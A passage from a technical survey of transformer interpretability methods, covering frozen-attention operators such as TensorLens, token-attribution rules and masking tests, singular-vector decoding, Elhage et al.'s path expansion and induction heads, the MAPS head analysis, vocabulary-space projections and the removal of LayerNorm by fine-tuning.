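Because the operator is exact at X, its output at X + ε is F(X) + 𝒯ε. The error is therefore the difference between 𝒯ε and the true change F(X + ε) − F(X), so its size is at most the sum of their sizes.

Nothing about transformers enters this argument, so every affine map that is exact at X satisfies the inequality. That includes the rank-one matrix from the beginning of this section, and also the map that ignores its input and always returns F(X). Applying the bound to x² with a step from 3 to 3.1 gives:

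| Map | Slope | Bound from Proposition 1 | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 9 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| frozen, 3x | 3 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| tangent, 6x − 9 | 6 | 1.21 | 0.01 |

The bound ranks the three maps in the reverse of their true order. The map whose output does not depend on its input gets the best guarantee, because its slope of zero removes the first term and the second term is the same for all maps.

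The second term is also the change in the network's output, which the operator should predict. Evaluating it requires running the network on X + ε, after which the operator is no longer needed. If one already knew that F changes little near X, the proposition would imply that a frozen operator with a small norm also changes little, which is correct but modest. Atad and colleagues describe the idea behind the proof as first-order approximation. The error of a real first-order approximation, such as the tangent, shrinks with the square of the step, but the proposition does not guarantee this.

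The architecture does come into the other half of the proof, which bounds ‖𝒯‖ by a product over layers. For attention, the factor in each layer is 1 plus √L times the sum of the norms of the heads' OV matrices. With 128 tokens, twelve heads and norms of 1, that is about 137, and twelve such layers multiply to more than 10²⁵ before the feed-forward layers contribute anything. A number of that size excludes nothing. (The appendix also divides by the smallest variance in each normalisation where it should divide by the smallest standard deviation, so the printed bound can be too low when the variance exceeds 1.)

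Atad and colleagues point out that older ways of combining attention maps cannot provide such a bound. This is true in general, because the combined maps do not reproduce the output at X. Proposition 1 separates exact maps from inexact ones but cannot rank the exact ones.

### What freezing leaves unexplained

The most common complaint about frozen attention is that it takes for granted what people often want to know. Imagine a head that, on reaching a surname, looks back for the first name and copies it. The frozen operator shows how much of the first name's vector arrived. The surname made the head look there, but if the head copies nothing from the surname's own vector, the surname's entries for this head are zero. Replace it with a different word and the head may look elsewhere, and the output may change completely. A zero in the frozen operator therefore doesn't mean that a token had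 no influence. (The attribution graphs in *DifFRACT* (2026) freeze the same pathway, and there the match on the recorded input holds by definition, because the method adds whatever error remains as a constant.)

A related argument concerns interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation in the middle of the network and observes the effect. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt writes the residual stream at a late layer as a matrix, whose columns are the outputs of all the earlier layers, multiplied by a vector of ones. Although this product looks linear, adding a vector v at some layer does not just add v, or a simple function of v, to everything downstream. Every later layer receives a different input and computes a different output, so the matrix itself changes. Every neural network would count as linear by this standard, because, as Hewitt adds, a network without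 skip connections can be written the same way with zeros in place of most of the ones.

His matrix is cruder than the frozen operator, since its columns are finished layer outputs in which the weights aren't visible, but the same argument applies to the frozen operator. In the running example, the second token's vector is (6,6) before the feed-forward layer and (6,7) after it. If we subtract 2 from its first channel before that layer, the frozen operator keeps the gate open and predicts 7 − 2 = 5 for the second channel. In the real network the hidden unit gets 4 − 5 = −1, its gate closes, and the result is 6. If we add 2 instead, the gate stays open and both give 9. With ReLU, the input can change somewhat before a gate flips, but softmax, GELU and normalisation generally shift with any change.

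Hewitt argues that researchers have to show by experiment that additive interventions work and cannot infer it from the form of the equations. He does not conclude that they fail, and many do work to some extent, perhaps because skip connections make it easier for training to find functions on which they work.

Defenders of the frozen operator can reply that they never claimed it would predict outputs for other inputs. It accounts completely for one computation, including the feed-forward layers and normalisations that attention maps leave out, and it needs no extra training. Golden, in the workshop version of his paper, also questions whether the neighbourhood of an input matters, since a language model only receives the embeddings of actual tokens and the nearby points correspond to no word.

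This answer is fair for the example of x² at 3.1. It is less convincing for the comparisons people usually want, such as replacing one word with another, because these change the input by a large amount and the old operator may not be accurate at the new input. Golden proposes computing a new operator for each text and looking for patterns across many of them, which he calls difficult but tractable. Computing one full operator for Llama 3.2 3B with eight tokens takes about ten seconds.

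He also computed an operator at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge", applied it to the embeddings of a different prompt, and blended the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Llama 3.1 8B, given a prompt about a trip to Arizona, placed a trail of that name in the Grand Canyon. Golden takes this as evidence that the operator captures meaning. These are pilot results, with one example for each of three models, and there may be a simpler explanation. At the models' final output, he found that the operators for individual tokens are often close to rank one, and a rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. If the operators at the intermediate layer are also close to rank one, the experiment amounts to adding a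 "Bridge" vector to the activations, and the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) might have worked just as well.

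## Reading the influence of tokens off the composed tensor

For each output token i, the frozen operator splits the output vector into one contribution per input token:

Y_i = Σ_j T_ij X_j + b_i

Here X_j is the vector of input token j, T_ij is the D × D block that leads from token j to token i, and b_i is the constant from the biases. A single block links the third token to the output at the ninth, but in the small GPT-2 that block has 589,824 entries. Atad and colleagues propose three rules for reducing each block to one number, which gives a grid that people can read at a glance, like an attention map.

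### From a block to one number

The norm rule uses ‖T_ij‖₂, which for a matrix normally means the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The rule therefore measures how strongly token j could affect token i if token j's vector pointed in the most favourable direction. The actual vector affects the result only by helping to determine the frozen patterns, scales and gates.

The input-output rule computes Y_iᵀ T_ij X_j from the actual input and output vectors. T_ij X_j is token j's contribution to the output vector Y_i, and its inner product with Y_i measures how far that contribution points along Y_i. Without biases, the contributions add up to Y_i, so the inner products add up to Y_iᵀY_i, the squared length of Y_i.

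The class rule replaces Y_i with the column of the unembedding matrix for one possible next word (or one class, in a classifier). The numbers then add up to the model's score for that word or class, apart from biases.

In the running example, the second output vector is (6,7). The block from token 1, [[0,0.5],[0.5,0.5]], maps the token's vector (1,2) to a contribution of (1,1.5). The block from token 2, [[1,0.5],[1.5,1.5]], maps (3,4) to (5,10.5). For the class rule, suppose some word's unembedding vector is (0,1), so its score is the second channel.

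| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the output | (1, 1.5) | (5, 10.5) | (0, −5) | (6, 7) |
| Norm rule | 0.81 | 2.38 | – | – |
| Input-output rule | 16.5 | 103.5 | −35 | 85 |
| Class rule, vector (0,1) | 1.5 | 10.5 | −5 | 7 |

Token 2 has more influence in every row, by about three to one under the norm rule and six or seven to one under the others. The gap is wider under the other rules partly because token 2's vector (3,4) is more than twice as long as (1,2), and the norm rule doesn't take that length into account.

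The norm is never negative, so it can't show that a token lowered a word's score. The input-output rule misses any part of a contribution that is perpendicular to the output. For example, if a token had contributed (7,−6) to the output (6,7), the rule would give it 42 − 42 = 0, although that contribution is as long as the output.

The class rule and the input-output rule each take one backward pass through the patched network. The norm rule takes 768 passes in the small GPT-2 because it needs the whole slice for the output position. The class rule is nearly the same as CP-LRP, a form of relevance propagation that freezes the attention weights, and may differ only in how it treats the activation functions.

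### Earlier ways of combining attention maps

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, was an earlier attempt to extend attention maps to whole models. It averages the attention patterns of each layer's heads and multiplies the averages of successive layers. The result has one number per pair of tokens and leaves out the OV matrices and feed-forward layers.

Later work improved each layer's map before combining the layers. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed value-weighted attention, which accounts for the vector a head moves after the value and output matrices are applied, so a high attention weight on a tiny vector contributes little. In 2021 they added the skip connection and the normalisation around attention. GlobEnc, which Modarressi and colleagues published in 2022, also includes the block's second normalisation and combines the layers by rollout. Kobayashi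 and colleagues added the feed-forward layer in 2023.

These methods reduce each layer to an L × L grid and then combine the grids, while TensorLens multiplies the full tensors and reduces the result at the end. The order matters because reducing a layer to a grid discards the information about which channels carry the content. Suppose a head in one layer has the OV matrix [[1,0],[0,0]], which writes only to channel 1, and a head in the next layer has [[0,0],[0,1]], which reads only from channel 2. Their product is zero, so nothing can pass through both heads. But each matrix has norm 1, so multiplying the layers' grids would show a connection as strong as the attention weights allow.

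### Masking tests

Atad and colleagues tested whether the tensor gives better rankings of tokens in practice by masking up to 30% of each input, starting with the tokens that a method ranked as most relevant. If the ranking is good, masking the top tokens should change the model's computation quickly. The preprint's text describes the measured effect as a fall in accuracy, but its tables and captions give the mean squared change in a final hidden state. This state is taken from a summary token in encoder models such as BERT and from the last token in models that predict the next word. The score is the area under the curve of this change against the share of masked tokens, so higher is better.

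The experiments compared the tensor with eight earlier aggregates. Each aggregate makes a map for every layer in one of four ways (plain attention, value-weighted attention, value-weighted attention with skip connection and normalisation, or GlobEnc's version), then combines the maps across layers by either multiplication, as in rollout, or averaging. The models included DeiT, an image classifier that treats image patches as tokens, and several language models, tested on texts of 128 tokens.

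| Model | Input-output rule | Norm rule | Best earlier aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | 0.82 | 0.66 | under 0.6 |
| BERT | 0.158 | 0.101 | under 0.09 |
| ModernBERT | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Gemma3-270M | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B | 3.603 | 3.708 | 3.708 |
| Pico-570M | 0.223 | 0.222 | 0.225 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.934 |

(Scores from different models aren't comparable, because their hidden states have different scales.)

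The tensor does clearly better in the first four rows, and Atad and colleagues found the same pattern in RoBERTa and a smaller DeiT. But most of that lead seems to come from projecting onto actual vectors. On ModernBERT, the best earlier score is 0.077. The norm rule, which already includes every component of the network, scores only 0.081, while the input-output rule scores 0.112. None of the earlier aggregates uses the model's output vector, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap they would close if they did.

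The eight aggregates also leave out some close competitors, including the 2023 method with feed-forward layers. Atad and colleagues didn't test relevance propagation either. They class it as a method for explaining one particular output, and they wanted maps that don't depend on a choice of output. The results therefore support multiplying whole tensors over multiplying attention maps, but they don't show whether the tensor ranks tokens better than CP-LRP does.

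The tensor's advantage disappears in Pythia-1B, Pico-570M and Phi-1.5, which predict the next token. The best earlier method ties with the tensor on Pythia and beats it on the other two, though only just on Pico. On Phi, two of the averaged maps score higher than every version of the tensor. Atad and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the originally predicted word changed. Those results are even closer, at 0.147 against 0.148 on Pythia and 0.143 against 0.144 on Phi. The tables give no error bars, so differences this small mean little.

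They tentatively suggest that models trained to predict the next token rely mostly on nearby text, which makes masking less informative. Any ranking that puts recent words near the top would then do well, even if it captured nothing else about the computation. A good control would mask the most recent tokens first, without using the model to rank them, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The explanation also fits the failure of rollout, which scores at best 0.306 on Pythia, compared with 3.483 for a plain average of the same attention maps. Because these models mask later tokens, multiplying the maps moves weight only towards the start of the text. With the attention pattern of the running example, the second token loses half its weight to the first in each layer and has 1/4096 left after twelve layers. Adding a skip connection with equal weight slows this down, but the second token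 still ends with only 3%. If rollout ranks the earliest tokens first, then masking 30% of a 128-token text leaves roughly the last ninety tokens untouched, and the model may hardly need the masked ones to predict the next word.

Gemma3-270M's mask also blocks attention to later tokens. Atad and colleagues tested the model after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the input-output rule scored twice as high as the best earlier method. This suggests that the task matters more than the mask, but the texts were different too, since the next-token tests used Wikipedia articles.

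Masking tests whether the token ranking is still useful after the input changes, which the operator's exactness at one input cannot show. Masking a token makes the network compute new attention patterns, scales and gates, so a ranking from the old operator could easily be useless. In the encoder models, it remained useful. However, the test uses only the order of the tokens. Squaring all the numbers from the norm rule would leave the ranking and the test result unchanged, so masking can't confirm that one token contributed twice as much as another.

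A high score also doesn't mean the ranking identifies the reasons for a prediction. A text with almost a third of its words masked is unlike the model's usual input, and the hidden state may change a lot for that reason alone. Conversely, if a review contains redundant words such as "superb" and "excellent", masking one may change the hidden state very little, even if the model used both.

### Applying the operator to a new sentence

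In another experiment, Atad and colleagues use the tensor to compute outputs for sentences other than the ones it came from. The experiment builds on work by Hernandez and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that a linear map can sometimes replace a language model on a relation such as profession to workplace. The same map takes "teacher" to "school" and "doctor" to "hospital". Hernandez and colleagues derived each map from the Jacobian of the model's prediction with respect to the subject word.

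Atad and colleagues instead averaged the frozen operators, including their bias constants, for three examples of a relation. They put the other two examples before each one as a prompt, which made the model more likely to give the intended kind of answer. They then applied the averaged operator to new subjects and counted how often its top answer matched that of the full model, Pythia-1B. They repeated this for six random splits into training and test examples, with relations about facts, common sense and social biases.

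On most relations, the averaged tensor agreed with the model more often than the Jacobian method did. On some, such as guessing a person's age from an occupation, both did little better than chance. Atad and colleagues attribute this to the limits of describing the model by linear maps of the input.

The comparison puts the older method at a disadvantage. Hernandez and colleagues designed it for hidden states in the middle of the network, where the model has already partly processed the subject, but here it had to start from the input embeddings. Atad and colleagues chose this so that both methods would cover the same computation, and they note that the original work had tried starting from the embeddings only as a side experiment. They also searched for the best value of a factor that rescales the Jacobian. The comparison is fair for maps that start at the embeddings, but it doesn't show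 that TensorLens beats the older method in its intended setting.

It provides some evidence that a frozen operator can be useful on inputs other than its own, but the conditions were favourable. Each block of the tensor belongs to a pair of positions, so averaging only makes sense for texts of equal length. Atad and colleagues therefore kept only the examples with the most common number of tokens. They also dropped test cases in which the correct answer was not among the model's twenty most likely words. Sentences that share a template and a length probably produce similar attention patterns, so freezing those patterns should do less harm than it would between unrelated texts.

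Atad and colleagues have published their code, with a demonstration for text and images. The code supports the OPT and Llama families as well as models from the paper. As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published a test of these results or an application of the tensor.

### What the singular vectors decode to

Collapsing a block into one number hides what the token contributes. Golden takes a different approach and breaks each block of the detached Jacobian into its main directions. His matrix for input token j is the block from token j to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. Its singular value decomposition is

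T_ij = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the singular values s in descending order. The inner product of v₁ with the token's vector determines how much of the output direction u₁ the block produces, and the same goes for the later pairs. The largest value, s₁, is the number that the norm rule reports.

To turn these directions into words, Golden finds the input embeddings most similar to each v and multiplies each u by the unembedding matrix. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decode to "most" and "first". The input directions decode to words such as "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to others with no clear connection to the sentence.

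He also applied the method after each layer. The early layers give unintelligible words, and readable ones appear fairly suddenly in later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which continues the same sentence with "Golden", general words about bridges come first, followed by names from the San Francisco area. Qwen 3 14B predicts "only", and its later layers yield "highway", "exit" and "coast". But at layer 28, one of its three leading directions for the third token decodes to "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Kuwait", so treating each list of words as a step in the model's reasoning would be risky.

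For a wider sample, Golden compared Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases. In the journal version of his paper, he reports that the leading direction in both models decodes to common continuations in 21 phrases, such as "the" and "a" after "To see". In 38, Qwen's later directions decode to some words in other languages, mostly Chinese, such as the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window after "The broken". Golden concludes that both models first set up likely and grammatical continuations and then add meaning. Twenty-one phrases in 100 are weak support for such a general conclusion, and he acknowledges that the range of examples is limited.

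The predicted word also appears often for a simpler reason. A block close to rank one always contributes roughly a multiple of u₁, and the contributions add up to the output vector, from which the model predicts "most". We would therefore expect at least one of the leading directions to point towards "most", so finding the word there adds little to knowing the prediction.

The blocks are close to rank one by Golden's measure, the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For the first token, the stable rank averages 1.01 in Qwen and 1.06 in Llama. Golden infers that a few directions are enough to approximate the whole computation and that language models work in "extremely low-dimensional subspaces".

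Even for a single text, a low stable rank doesn't guarantee that the leading direction accounts for most of the output. The matrix [[1,0],[0,0.1]] has singular values 1 and 0.1, so its stable rank is 1.01. Multiplying it by the vector (0.01,1) gives (0.01,0.1), so the weaker direction produces ten times as much output as the stronger one. Ruling this out requires multiplying the leading terms by the token's actual vector and checking how much of the contribution they reproduce.

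It is even harder to generalise from one text to the whole model, because a function can have a low-rank operator at each input and still be very high-dimensional. For example, a lookup table that returned a different vector for each text could have a rank-one operator at every text, while its outputs together spanned the entire space. A better test of Golden's claim would be to compute operators for many texts and measure how many directions they span together.

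Golden's results also give a reason for caution about the norm rule. In the six models he compared on the bridge sentence, the first token had the largest singular values. In Llama, that token is a marker that opens every text. The norm rule would rank it as the most influential token in the sentence, although it does not distinguish one sentence from another. Golden thinks these matrices mix information about position with information about meaning.

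### Influence and interaction

All these methods start from an operator that sums separate contributions from the tokens. In language, the effect of one word often depends on another, which such a sum can't show directly.

Take a sentiment model that gives "good" a score of 2 and "not good" a score of −2, with 0 for "not" alone or for neither word. If n and g are 1 when "not" and "good" are present and 0 otherwise, the score is

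s = 2g − 4ng

For "not good", freezing n at 1 turns this into the linear map −2g. It gives the right answer, −2, but attributes all of it to "good" and nothing to "not". Someone reading the coefficients would conclude that "good" is a negative word and "not" is irrelevant. (Freezing g instead is just as exact and gives 2 to "good" and −4 to "not", which looks more sensible here.)

In a transformer, "not" could have this effect by changing an attention pattern, as the surname did in the earlier example, or by closing a gate. The effect then appears only in the frozen operator's coefficient for "good", and no entry shows that this coefficient would have been +2 without "not".

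Atad and colleagues' operator does not show such effects, although they call it an "attention-interaction tensor" of high order. The order is only the number of indices. Once the tensor is fixed, the output is linear in the input, and no term multiplies one token's vector by another's.

Recovering the interaction takes more runs. With f for the score and 0 for a missing word, it is

f(not, good) − f(not, 0) − f(0, good) + f(0, 0) = −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4

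which is the coefficient of ng in the formula. For a text of 128 tokens there are 8,128 pairs, so measuring every pair by masking takes 8,257 runs, including the original text and the runs with one token masked. Even then, each number describes the pair only in the context of that text, and groups of three or more words would need further runs. A network whose output is a polynomial in its input has coefficients for such products in its formula, and in a bilinear layer they form the interaction matrix.

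## What can be composed from the weights alone in a standard transformer

A standard transformer has no complete formula of this kind, but some of the products in it involve only weights, and one can multiply these out before choosing an input text. Elhage and colleagues did this in 2021 for small language models with attention layers but no feed-forward layers. They left biases out of the equations and handled normalisation separately, as a rescaling.

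### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

Let V be the vocabulary size, and let t be the L × V matrix whose row i is zero except for a 1 in the column of the token at position i. Let E and U be the embedding and unembedding matrices. The input to the first layer is then X = tE.

In a transformer with no layers, the scores are tEU. The product EU is a V × V table whose row for a token contains the scores of all possible next tokens. Since the scores depend only on the current token, training can at best make them approximate bigram statistics, the log-probabilities of one token following another. The same product appears in every transformer as the path that bypasses all the layers. Elhage and colleagues found that this path often covers pairs that more general rules would miss, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

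An attention layer with its skip connection contributes the factor I + Σ_h B_hᵀ ⊗ A_h. For a model with one such layer, multiplying out gives the scores

tEU + Σ_h A_h t (E B_h U)

Each term is a path from the input to the output, either direct or through one head. The V × V matrix E B_h U is the head's OV table. Its row for "keep" shows how much full attention to "keep" would raise or lower each possible next token's score.

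The head's other table is inside the attention pattern:

A_h = softmax(t (E R_h Eᵀ) tᵀ / √64)

Here R_h = W_Q W_Kᵀ is the QK matrix, 64 is the width of a head, and the softmax includes the mask. The QK table E R_h Eᵀ has an entry for every pair of vocabulary tokens. Each entry is a fixed coefficient for the product of two tokens, and the frozen operator has no such coefficients.

Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, each made up of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that becomes more likely. They found many by searching the tables for large entries. For example, when "Israel" appears earlier in the text and "K" is the current token, one head raises the score of "nes", as in Knesset. Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copy, raising the score of the token they attend to.

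We can also predict mistakes from the tables. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV table raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" after "keep". This helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but the head must also raise "bay" after "keep in" and "mind" after "keep at", because the OV row for "keep" is the same whichever token attends to it. Other heads may correct the error. Elhage and colleagues found many such pairings in the weights.

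To find out how strongly a skip-trigram acts in a particular text, one still has to compute the softmax. In a one-layer model, ignoring position, the weights determine the ratio between the attention to two earlier tokens: it is e raised to the difference of their scores. They do not determine the amount. If "keep" has a score of 3 and ten other tokens have a score of 1 each, "keep" gets 42% of the attention. With a hundred such tokens it gets 7%. (Position matters too, and a few heads in these models attend mainly by position.)

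### A test for copying

Each head has two tables, and for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore tried to summarise the OV table by its eigenvalues, as a test for copying. An eigenvector of this table is a weighted combination of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the combination raises the scores of the same combination. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a large majority of positive eigenvalues suggests that the head copies.

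The table's eigenvalues can be calculated from a much smaller matrix. The table is the product of E W_V, which has 64 columns, and W_O U, which has 64 rows. Multiplying these factors in the opposite order gives a 64 × 64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copy significantly, which agrees with inspection of their tables. Elhage and colleagues call the evidence strong but not conclusive, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores. For example, the table [[−1, 2], [−3, 4]] has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to its first token lowers that token's score by 1. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own scores on average.

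### Two layers: virtual heads and induction heads

With g for the heads of the first layer and h for those of the second, a two-layer model has the scores

tEU + Σ_g A_g t E B_g U + Σ_h A_h t E B_h U + Σ_g Σ_h A_h A_g t (E B_g B_h U)

Each term of the double sum acts like a separate head with the pattern A_h A_g and the OV matrix B_g B_h. Elhage and colleagues call these virtual attention heads. The two successive heads in the earlier hand calculation formed a virtual head with the pattern [[1,0],[0.75,0.25]]. If one head attends to the previous clause and another to the subject of a clause, their virtual head could attend to the subject of the previous clause.

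The patterns A_h contain further composition, because the second layer calculates them from token vectors that the first layer has already changed. Each side of the attention score now has thirteen parts in a model with twelve heads per layer: the original embedding and the output of each first-layer head. That makes 169 terms for every pair of positions. One of them combines the current token's embedding with what head g has added at an earlier position j:

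(1/√64) Σ_k A_g[j,k] · S[t_i, t_k], where S = E R_h B_gᵀ Eᵀ

Here t_i is the token at position i, and S is another table over the vocabulary, computed from the weights alone. If head g always attends to the previous token, the sum reduces to S[t_i, t_{j−1}], so the score at position j depends on the token just before it. If S also has its largest entries on the diagonal, head h attends to positions right after an earlier copy of the current token.

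In "the quick brown fox … the quick brown", head h therefore attends from the second "brown" to "fox". If the head's OV table copies, the head raises the score of "fox" as the next word. Elhage and colleagues call such a head an induction head. It can continue a repeated phrase even if the phrase never occurred in training. The match depends on the first "brown", but the frozen operator does not show that token's effect on the attention pattern.

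Elhage and colleagues used both weights and runs to establish this mechanism:

| Finding in the two-layer model | From the weights | From runs on text |
|---|---|---|
| One first-layer head attends to the previous token | – | its attention patterns |
| Some second-layer heads use that head's output in their keys | size of the product of the two heads' matrices, compared with random matrices | – |
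| These heads match and copy tokens | mostly positive eigenvalues of S and the OV tables | – |
| They continue arbitrary repetitions | – | attention on random tokens, repeated three times |
| Virtual heads contribute little | small products of OV matrices | loss after removing their paths |

Removing the paths through virtual heads requires an indirect method, because no single activation in the network corresponds to them. Elhage and colleagues first saved all attention patterns and kept them fixed. They then ran the model, saving each head's output but adding none of it to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In the next run they added the saved outputs, which each head had computed from the original embeddings without using another head's output. Comparing the loss of successive runs showed that single heads, especially in the second layer, accounted for most of the reduction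 in loss and that virtual heads added little.

A later correction affects the second row of the table. A bug in the matrix library had made the original diagram show too little composition between heads. The corrected calculation, from the same weights, still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism is less minimal than it first seemed.

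### How the number of paths grows

A layer with twelve heads and a skip connection has thirteen paths through it. Two such layers have 13² = 169 paths: one that skips both layers, 24 that pass through a single head, and 144 that pass through a head in each layer, called virtual heads. Twelve layers, as in the small GPT-2, have 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³. Each path has its own vocabulary table, and these counts leave out the feed-forward layers.

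The essay *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability* concludes that path expansion helps only if relatively few paths account for most of the model's behaviour. Restricting twelve layers to paths through at most two heads leaves 9,649 paths, few enough for a program to search. Whether the other paths matter in a large model has to be tested empirically, because the number of terms doesn't settle it. Virtual heads contributed little in one two-layer model, but that is weak evidence about deeper models, where Elhage and colleagues expect them to matter more.

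Even the one-layer model can be understood only in a limited sense. Elhage and colleagues compare it to a giant linear regression or a large database. Every entry has a known meaning, but there are too many entries for a person to keep in mind.

### Reading a head without its attention pattern

In deeper models, the QK table over the vocabulary covers only one of the many terms in an attention score. We can instead ignore the attention pattern and work out what a head would do if it attended to a given token. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) does this for whole models with a method called MAPS.

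They compute each head's OV table and compare it with lists of word pairs, such as countries and their capitals. For each pair, they check whether the capital is among the top 10 entries in the country's row for most models, or the top 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They count a head as implementing the relation if at least 15% of the pairs pass. They tested 20 relations on six models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B.

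To check the results, they ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and looked at which words each head's output promoted. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with those from the runs at 0.85 for capitals and 0.86 for past tenses. For a word's last letter the correlation was only 0.36, but it rose to 0.67 when they forced each head to attend only to the word itself. A head's effect on a word can therefore depend on context that its OV table leaves out. The correlations are across heads, and most heads probably have little to do with any one relation, so a few strong heads could account for much of the agreement.

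Removing heads and measuring the effect gives better evidence. In one set of results, removing the heads that MAPS had linked to capitals reduced accuracy on questions about capitals from 0.97 to zero. Removing random heads left it at 0.95, and accuracy on control tasks hardly changed. However, removing the heads for comparatives such as "bigger" also reduced accuracy on control tasks, from 0.92 to 0.63.

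For heads that fit no prepared list, Elhelo and Geva gave the most prominent entries to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it for a description. This produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head extends time periods, from day to month and from month to year. All of these readings use the original token embeddings as inputs, while a head in layer 20 receives vectors that nineteen layers have changed. They also leave open when the head attends to the word in question. (Later work attributes attention scores to sparse features, and other researchers have used OV and QK tables to prove bounds on what small models do.)

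A singular value decomposition can summarise an OV matrix without a prepared list of relations. It gives

B_h = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

with at most 64 terms for a head of width 64. Multiplying E by p₁ ranks the tokens by how strongly they activate the first term, and multiplying q₁ᵀ by U ranks the next tokens that it promotes. Golden decoded his operators in a similar way, but those depended on a text, whereas B_h does not. Millidge and colleagues had explored this use of singular vectors by early 2023.

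Splitting a head into the singular vectors of B_h is less arbitrary than splitting it into the columns of W_V and the rows of W_O. Multiplying W_V by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix, and W_O by its inverse, changes those columns and rows but not B_h or its singular vectors (unless two singular values are equal, or one flips the signs of a pair). Multiplying the learned factors γ of the preceding normalisation into B_h, instead of keeping them separate, does change the singular vectors, although the network's output stays the same. As with Golden's operators, a large singular value doesn't guarantee a large contribution.

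### Feed-forward layers

A feed-forward layer is a sum over hidden units. Each unit contributes φ(x·k)v, where k is its column of M₁ and v is its row of M₂. The weights determine everything up to the unit's input and everything from its output onwards. In a model with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer, ignoring normalisation, Ek lists how strongly each current token excites the unit, and E B_h k lists the same for tokens that head h attends to. vU shows which next tokens the unit promotes. In a deeper model, M₂M₁′ gives the direct connections from every unit in one layer to every unit in a later layer, where M₁′ is the later layer's first matrix.

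One can't multiply these tables through the unit, because φ applies to the sum of the unit's inputs. In the running example, the hidden unit receives 6 at the second token, 3 through the skip connection and 3 through the attention head. After subtracting 5, it outputs 1. Either contribution alone would give 3 − 5 = −2, and the unit would output 0. The output therefore isn't a sum of separate effects from each path.

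This affects most of the network, because feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimate that less than the remaining third can be understood without those layers, because many attention heads interact with them.

The usual alternative is to read k and v separately as lists of words. Geva and colleagues projected the output vectors v into the vocabulary, and *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) later extended the idea to all of a transformer's weight matrices. For vectors that read from the residual stream, such as k, the algebra calls for an inverse of the embedding matrix. The paper uses the transpose instead, because a person can read only the few highest-ranking words, and with the standard inverse those words represented the vector badly.

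In GPT-2 medium, Dar and colleagues found units about months, organs and the media, and heads that connect words by gender or geography. These examples don't show what is typical, because they picked the heads by hand from 384 and drew the units from the roughly 5% whose top hundred words for k and v overlap by at least 15%.

They also ran the model on 60 film reviews and found that the words from the most active weight vectors overlapped more with those from the layer's output than with those from a random hidden state. The model therefore uses some of the readable content when it runs.

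The reading can also show what further training has changed. Dar and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the differences in its weights into the vocabulary. Many of these differences yielded words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This worked only for the weights that read from the residual stream, not for those that write to it, so an analyst who checked only the output vectors v would have missed the change. Dar and colleagues call this curious but don't explain it.

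To test whether different models share this vocabulary space, they used it to connect the lower layers of one GPT-2 model to the top layers of another that they had trained on reviews. Three of eleven attempts reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The vocabulary seems to capture part of what the vectors represent, but the low success rate suggests that the conversion loses much of it.

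The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) still names as the method's main limitation its assumption that vectors in the middle of the network use the same directions as the output vocabulary, which they need not do. The title of *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) indicates that how to separate the contents of a single unit's weights also remains a research topic. Even a perfect word list for k and v would describe the two ends of a unit but not the gate between them.

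### Removing normalisation

Normalisation is a smaller obstacle. Elhage and colleagues note that dividing by σ changes a path's strength but not its table. However, paths through different layers are scaled differently, so one can't compare their importance from the weights alone.

Fine-tuning can also remove the division from a trained model. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for the small GPT-2 with 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

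They replace σ with a constant equal to its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they replace one normalisation at a time and train for a while before the next. They start with the normalisations before the feed-forward layers, then replace those before attention, and finally the one before the unembedding. An extra term in the training objective keeps σ similar across tokens.

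As a control, they trained copies of the models for the same number of steps with normalisation in place. The table gives the loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token) on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages:

| Model | Training steps | With normalisation | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
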